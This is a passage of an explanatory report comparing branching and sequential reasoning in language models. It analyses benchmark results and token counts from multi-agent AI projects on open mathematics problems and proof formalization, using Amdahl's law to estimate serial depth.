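Measuring what branching saves requires comparison with a similar model that reasons in sequence. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model. For the branching copy, GPT-5 rewrote 959 of Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains with branches. The copy learned from these, then from 17,491 of its own correct branching answers, and finally through reinforcement learning. Each correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for making the longest path shorter than the total length of the reasoning. The other copy had reinforcement learning on the same problems but reasoned in sequence.

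The table shows both models' accuracy and their average token counts in thousands. The speed-up is an average over problems, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the averages.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, sequential | Accuracy, branching | Tokens, sequential | Longest path, branching | Total tokens, branching | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19.4 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 1.14× |
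| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24.6 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 1.03× |
| AMC 2023 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 13.8 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 1.16× |
| MATH500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 1.23× |
| Minerva | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 1.53× |
| OlympiadBench | 65.0% | 63.5% | 15.2 | 12.8 | 15.5 | 1.21× |

Average accuracy was 71.9% with branches and 72.2% without. Branches made solving 1.14 to 1.53 times as fast on five benchmarks, but gave almost no speed-up on AIME 2025, where the sequential chains were longest. Some individual problems took less than a third as long with branches, while others took slightly longer.

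Lian and colleagues warn against measuring efficiency by internal parallelism, the branching model's total tokens divided by its own longest path. On AIME 2025 this ratio was 1.18, but the real speed-up was only 1.03. The branching model generated 27,300 tokens per problem, compared with 24,600 for the sequential model, so much of what it ran in parallel was extra work. It has to generate a plan for each group of branches, and the branches sometimes repeat the same work because they don't have access to one another's output. In one failure the paper describes, two branches both calculated how many times 5 divides 42!.

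Internal parallelism was clearly higher than the real speed-up on three of the six benchmarks. On Minerva it was lower, at 1.14 against 1.53, because the branching model wrote less in total than the sequential one. Most of the speed-up there came from shorter reasoning, which a sequential model could presumably learn too.

The longest path can also stay long when most of the tokens are inside branches. In the chains that GPT-5 rewrote for ThreadWeaver, 77% of the tokens were in parallel blocks, with 2.6 branches per block on average. If the branches had been equally long, the longest path would have been about half as long as the whole chain. It was about 74% as long, presumably because one branch in each block was often much longer than the others.

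Multiverse's results are similar. Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on their rewritten chains, and its accuracy was within about one point of a sequential version's on four benchmarks. The model's internal parallelism was only 1.15 to 1.18, even though nearly all of the original chains contained parallelizable steps.

#### Parason's 1.7-fold acceleration

Zhang and colleagues report a larger average acceleration, about 1.7 times, but this is internal parallelism again. After reinforcement learning with the largest reward for trials, their 8-billion-parameter model's ratio of total tokens to longest path rose from 1.27 to 1.71, and its longest path grew from 14,100 to 15,700 tokens. Total tokens therefore appear to have risen from about 18,000 to 27,000. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 78.3% to 80.4%.

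The model had therefore learned to do more work in parallel, but its longest path had become slightly longer. Across all twelve versions trained with reinforcement learning, the longest path ranged from 13,200 to 16,600 tokens. Getting more attempts in nearly the same waiting time is useful, but it doesn't show that the original chain could have been 1.7 times shorter.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the AIME 2024 problems by difficulty. The longest path averaged 12,500 tokens on the 13 easy problems and 29,000 on the six hard ones. Both the longest path and the total grew about 2.3-fold, although they describe the path as growing much more slowly. Even with branches, this model used far more sequential tokens on harder problems, as the necessity claim predicts, but six problems and one small model are weak evidence for that claim.

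### Runs that pass on their findings

Parallel search has worked better on puzzles that consist almost entirely of trials. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny 228-million-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle like the one above but with a different target each time. The model learned from examples generated by a search program. At any point it could hand parts of the search to parallel child runs, which received only what the parent run passed on. A child that found a solution returned it without the failed attempts, and the parent continued.

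With about 20,000 tokens in total, Adaptive Parallel Reasoning solved 80.1% of the puzzles, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote among sequential searches. Even a perfect checker would have raised the sequential score only to 68.4%, the share of puzzles for which at least one of eight searches found a right answer.

Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, mostly by making the search wider. The number of child runs rose by 34%, from 6.1 to 8.2, while the average length of each run rose by 22%. When the researchers made the model use about ten child runs, its accuracy was nearly the same before and after this training (83.2% and 83.3%), so the training apparently didn't teach it to choose better moves.

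This supports the claim about compute for Countdown, where a failed attempt gives little information about what to try next. But each sequential search was limited to 4,096 tokens, after which the only option was to start another. That limit may explain some of the gap, as in the equal-budget experiments that cut chains short. With fewer than about 4,000 tokens in total, the branching model did worse than the sequential one because it used some of them to manage its child runs.

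#### Several rounds of full chains

*PaCoRe* applies coordinated search to harder mathematics and passes only each run's conclusion from one round to the next. The setting that uses the most compute has 32 runs in the first round, four in the second and one in the third.

On the 2025 problems of HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, the starting model scored 75.4% with one chain. A majority vote among 256 chains raised this to only 84.7%, using 12.4 million tokens per problem. PaCoRe scored 88.1% with four parallel runs followed by a final one, using 243,000 tokens.

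Part of that advantage comes from extra training. The developers trained PaCoRe on mathematics problems for which most of the messages it received were wrong, so that copying the majority answer would fail. During training, it got better at finding the right answer even when every message was wrong, which voting on the messages could not do.

At its highest setting, PaCoRe's longest path is also about three times as long as the starting model's usual chain. Its 37 runs average about 48,500 tokens each, and three of them have to run in sequence, which makes the longest path roughly 146,000 tokens. Internal parallelism would be about 12, but the answer takes about three times as long to arrive as it would from one chain.

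In another test, the developers compared a wide first round with a series of single runs, each reading only the previous run's conclusion. With the same number of runs, the wide version scored higher on HMMT. A possible reason is that a model can commit to a bad approach early and be unable to recover, which *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a prefix trap. Several independent starts make that less likely. But each run in the series also lost the previous run's working, so the test doesn't show that parallel runs beat one continuous chain.

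### What Amdahl's law can and can't tell us

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest speed-up possible when part of a task has to run in order. If s is the serial share of the work and N is the number of processors,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With unlimited processors, the second term disappears and the speed-up is 1/s. A task that is half serial can therefore never run more than twice as fast.

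If unlimited processors gave only a 1.7-fold speed-up, the serial share, meaning the fraction of the work that must be done in sequence, would be 1/1.7, or about 59%. In a chain of 10,000 tokens, about 5,900 would have to be generated one after another. ThreadWeaver's average speed-up of 1.22 would imply a serial share of 82%.

The 59% figure is only an illustration, because it assumes unlimited parallelism and these models divide their work into only a few branches. With three equal branches, a 1.7-fold speed-up would imply a serial share of 38%. The law also assumes that the total work stays the same, but Parason's rose by about half.

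Even an exact figure for how much of a chain could run in parallel would describe only that chain, not the problem. If a model adds a long list of numbers one at a time, the whole chain counts as serial in this analysis, even though the model could have added pairs of numbers side by side. Rewriting a chain can reveal independent steps in the method the model used, but it won't produce a method that needs fewer sequential steps.

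The amount of parallelism also depends on instructions and training. On AIME 2024, Multiverse's internal parallelism was 1.04 with an ordinary prompt and 1.18 with a prompt to think in parallel. ThreadWeaver's bonus reaches its maximum when the longest path is 40% shorter than the total, a ratio of 1.67, so training doesn't directly reward parallelism beyond that point. Xie and Lian report that another system, Parallel-R1, went back to reasoning in sequence after its developers removed the reward for branching.

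All of these mathematics models also started from models that had learned to reason in sequence, and much of their early training material was rewritten sequential chains. A model that learned to branch from the beginning might find quite different solutions, so the true serial share could be lower. It could also be higher, because rewriting a chain with hindsight could make steps look more independent than they were when the model first wrote them.

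Much of the chains' length appears to be search over alternatives, which a model could in principle try in parallel. That favours the cost claim for the part of a chain spent searching. So far, though, parallel search has done little to shorten the longest path without making results worse. Compared with a sequentially trained copy, ThreadWeaver shortened the path by only about an eighth on average, from 15,100 tokens to 13,200.

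## How AI systems have solved open mathematical problems

Branching has saved small models little time on competition problems, but the largest AI projects in mathematics run far more work in parallel. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that had been open for decades, including two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Most published accounts describe many agents working at once. Each agent is a copy of a model that repeatedly writes a chain of thought, uses tools such as a programming environment, and reads the results.

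The accounts rarely show which results depended on which, but they usually include the elapsed time. That time sets an upper bound on serial depth, because a chain of dependent tokens can't be longer than what one agent could write in it.

### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are spaced, and the hypothesis is that all the relevant ones lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

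Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. In the first session, which Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* dates to late July, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second session, in August, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs). Two developed the key ideas, and 13 others gave those two ideas to work with. Another 30 looked for new ideas and found nothing useful, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent messages like "keep going".

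This work was coordinated, since ideas passed from 13 agents to two and the checkers needed an argument to check. Anthropic released detailed transcripts but didn't state in its announcement how many rounds of exchange there were.

Sixty agents sounds very parallel, but the token count suggests otherwise. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total. Anthropic doesn't give the writing speed, so suppose that one agent writes 80 tokens a second. In 36 hours it would write

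80 × 3,600 × 36 ≈ 10.4 million tokens

At that speed, producing 31 million tokens in 36 hours would take an average of about three agents writing at once. Three is probably too high, because the 31 million tokens cover both sessions, while the 36 hours cover only the second. If a third of the tokens came from the first session, the average drops to two. If the agents wrote at half the assumed speed, these averages double. More agents may have been active at once, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a script to finish, and these agents ran 2,400 commands.

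A single agent writing at 80 tokens a second could have produced all 31 million tokens in about four and a half days, so using 60 subagents may have done little more than save a few days. But one agent couldn't have kept that much text in its context at once, and it could have followed a bad early choice for the rest of the run.

After Anthropic published the result, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri spent a couple of hours on Claude's paper and gave up on it. Lamzouri then read the earlier papers it drew on and found a much simpler proof of the same bound. Knowing already that the bound could be proved was a big advantage, but the length of the search that led to the first proof is still a poor measure of how many steps the problem needs.

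### A 50-year-old conjecture in under an hour

Several mathematicians conjectured in the 1970s that every network has a set of loops in which each link belongs to exactly two loops, as long as no single link is the only connection between two parts of the network. This is called the cycle double cover conjecture. For example, a tetrahedron is a network of four points and six links. Its four triangular faces are loops, and each link belongs to exactly two of them.

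GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, proved the conjecture in just under an hour with 64 subagents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. OpenAI's staff had prompted it to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he thinks most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort.

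The only human guidance was the choice of problem and that prompt, which also set out how to divide the work. Most agents were not to be told which approach looked most promising, so that they would explore on their own. Other agents tried to refute each candidate proof, using a list of typical errors. This method is close to independent sampling with a checker.

The problem may have suited that arrangement unusually well. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the proof short and elementary and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. He guesses that people tried the obvious version of the key step, saw it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations. Agents can try these in parallel. Bloom also traced the main ideas back to a 1983 paper, so human mathematicians had already done part of the sequential work.

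At 80 tokens a second, the agents could have written at most 288,000 tokens in sequence in an hour, and all 64 together could have written at most about 18 million. The sequential limit is about 16 times what DeepSeek-R1 used on the hardest competition problems in DeepSeek's tests. That's a long chain, but surprisingly short for a question that had been open for 50 years. Neither report gives the number of tokens or exchanges, so the agents may have used far fewer tokens than these limits allow.

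### Navier–Stokes with 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

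On 1 September, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. Some groups of agents tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Agents could send messages within their own group.

OpenAI had also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such a prompt and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first launch.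 GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. One agent writing 80 tokens a second would produce about 25 million tokens in 88 hours, so the total equals the output of about 5,000 agents writing in parallel without a break. The speed is an assumption, but even if agents wrote three times as fast, the total would equal the output of about 1,700 of them. By comparison, Parason's ratio of total tokens to longest path was only 1.7.

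That doesn't mean the agents worked 5,000 times as fast as one agent would have. By Amdahl's law, such a speed-up would be possible only if at most 0.02% of the work had to be done in sequence, and nobody has measured that share here. The agents probably used many of the 130 billion tokens on approaches that failed or on work that other agents had already done.

The typical agent also did substantial step-by-step reasoning before it told the others anything. Dividing tokens by messages gives about 48,000 tokens per message, which is ten minutes of writing at the assumed speed and almost exactly the average length of a run in PaCoRe.

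The larger stages also came in order, because no agent could build on the Euler solution until it was finished. If the agents working on it started at the first launch, it took more than half of the 88 hours and left 38 for everything based on it. OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds of exchange followed.

People made several of the important decisions in this project. For example, they chose an easier problem to start with, decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and chose when to share findings between groups. OpenAI executives put the project's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

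The upper limit on sequential tokens is probably the most useful number for the dispute about depth. If the assumed speed is about right, this model could settle a Millennium problem, starting from the existing literature, with at most about 25 million tokens in sequence, or 0.02% of what the agents wrote. That is still about 2,500 times as long as a typical chain of thought on a competition problem.

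### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers, according to Understanding AI.

Much less is public about how the computation was organised. Alpöge and Anthropic don't appear to have released the number of agents, tokens or rounds, and Anthropic declined to comment for the Hindustan Times article *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The available account is Alpöge's own letter, quoted at length in the newsletter thezvi, which includes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. In those 41 days one agent could write about 280 million tokens at the assumed speed, so the upper bound on depth is much looser than for Navier–Stokes.

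The letter describes far more human guidance than Anthropic's August result had. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", Alpöge writes. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz also said that Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore.

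The key step could easily mislead anyone looking for evidence about serial depth. The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for a related statement about function fields, which are number systems where functions take the place of whole numbers. His argument relies on counting how many times over a function equals zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested getting the same effect from a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, one after another, so it has about a million when X is a trillion.

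But nobody had to carry out a million lifts, because the proof covers every X at once, much as the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the first n whole numbers without adding them one by one. The length of a chain inside a mathematical argument differs from the length of the computation that found the argument.

The timeline is better evidence that results built on one another. Its first entry is the "Stepanov determinant", which OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the work on Alpöge's list starts from another company's result. The later steps took six weeks. Each may have involved a very wide search or a single long chain of reasoning, and we can't tell which without the missing figures.

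### Known proofs that agents can divide up

Formalizing a proof means translating it into a language like Lean. The mathematics is already known, which makes the work much easier to divide. Once the agents agree on the exact wording of an intermediate theorem, one can prove it while another uses it as if the proof were finished.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents formalized the theorem in 11 days with about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which. Humans contributed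 only occasional remarks about priorities and some encouragement.

The agents didn't have to prove the steps in the order the argument uses them. Wiles's reasoning about elliptic curves starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and then uses a step called the 3–5 switch. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, shows that the agents had proved the switch by the second day and were still working on Langlands–Tunnell on the fifth. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early.

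Three months later Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, used a third of the tokens, and produced a proof a seventh as long. The number of agents working in parallel can't explain all of the improvement, because the agents ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) from the first project.

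*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how 1,000 AI agents reconstructed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem held up the project after nearly everything else was done. The lead agent eventually put about 750 helpers on it, and they broke it into 2,418 subtasks, splitting pieces that were too large into smaller ones, up to ten levels down. They finished it at hour 28.4, and the whole proof passed its final check 18 minutes later.

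The second Fermat run comes closest of these projects to solving the same problem again with less depth. At 80 tokens a second, the longest chain could have been at most about 76 million tokens in the first run and about 8 million in the second. But both teams worked from a known proof, and the second team started with part of the first team's work.

The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a much larger proof, of about 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that formalized the proof in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint of about a hundred milestones that the agents received at the start. No one could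 have written such a blueprint for Navier–Stokes, because nobody knew which intermediate statements were true, let alone useful. Even with a blueprint, the project had to work around a problem in one published argument.

The table compares the four runs that have published token counts, again assuming 80 tokens a second.

| Run | Agents | Hours | Output tokens | Most that one agent could write | Average number writing |
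|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta zeros | About 60 | 36 | 31 million | 10 million | 3 |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 | 130 billion | 25 million | 5,100 |
| Fermat, August | Dozens | 264 | 6 billion | 76 million | 79 |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 | 2 billion | 8 million | 240 |

The number of agents is a poor guide to how many were writing at once. In the second Fermat run, only about a quarter of the agents would have been writing at any given moment. The two open problems are at opposite ends of the table, with an average of three agents writing at once for one and thousands for the other.

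The first Fermat run used about 460 tokens for every line of Lean in the result. At the same rate, 17 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis would take very roughly eight billion tokens, or an average of 28 agents writing for 41 days. Most of those tokens would go to writing the proof out in Lean, and finding the ideas could have taken far fewer or far more.

### Parallel work and faster writing as products

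Some of these arrangements are available as commercial products. Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, both from 2025, work on several lines of reasoning at once and compare or combine them before answering.

Anthropic recommends that customers who find its strongest models expensive divide the work between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a set-up in which Claude Fable 5 plans the work and assigns tasks to several agents running the cheaper Sonnet 5. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, this set-up reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. The result supports the claim that dividing the work saves money in web research, where many lookups don't depend on one another. For programming tasks, Anthropic reports that a more sequential set-up reached 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost.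 In that set-up, a Sonnet 5 agent does the work and calls Fable 5 for guidance about once per task.

Companies also sell serial speed. Customers can pay double to make Claude Fable 5.2 write 2.5 times as fast, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If the zeta agents had written at 2.5 times the assumed 80 tokens a second, one of them could have produced 26 million tokens in 36 hours, most of what the whole project used. Some customers presumably pay for speed because their work consists of steps that each depend on the last, and others because they dislike waiting.

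### Failed attempts and missing comparisons

Bloom remarked that companies attack many open problems at once and report only the successes, so outsiders can't work out how often a wide search fails. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement is a partial exception, because it gives a total of about 300 billion tokens for all the problems attempted, including about 170 billion for problems other than Navier–Stokes. These included the Euler question, but OpenAI reported no solution to any of the other Millennium problems. Anthropic also disclosed the 650 failed ideas and the 30 fruitless subagents, but they were part of a project that succeeded.

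OpenAI may also have used so many parallel agents because it was in a hurry. It started its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. A company that thinks a rival is ahead, and is willing to spend millions of dollars, will choose the fastest approach, even if a few agents working for months could have found the proof for much less. So the use of 10,000 agents is only weak evidence that running many agents in parallel is the cheaper way to find a proof.

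The agents' use of earlier results doesn't show that the problem needed long step-by-step computation. They built on the Euler solution and on each other's findings, as they would if the problem needed such computation, but also if sharing results only saved tokens. OpenAI's account doesn't include a second run with the same number of tokens but no messages between agents, or one that stopped each agent after a short chain of reasoning. No one has reported such a run for the zeta zeros, the cycle double cover conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis either.
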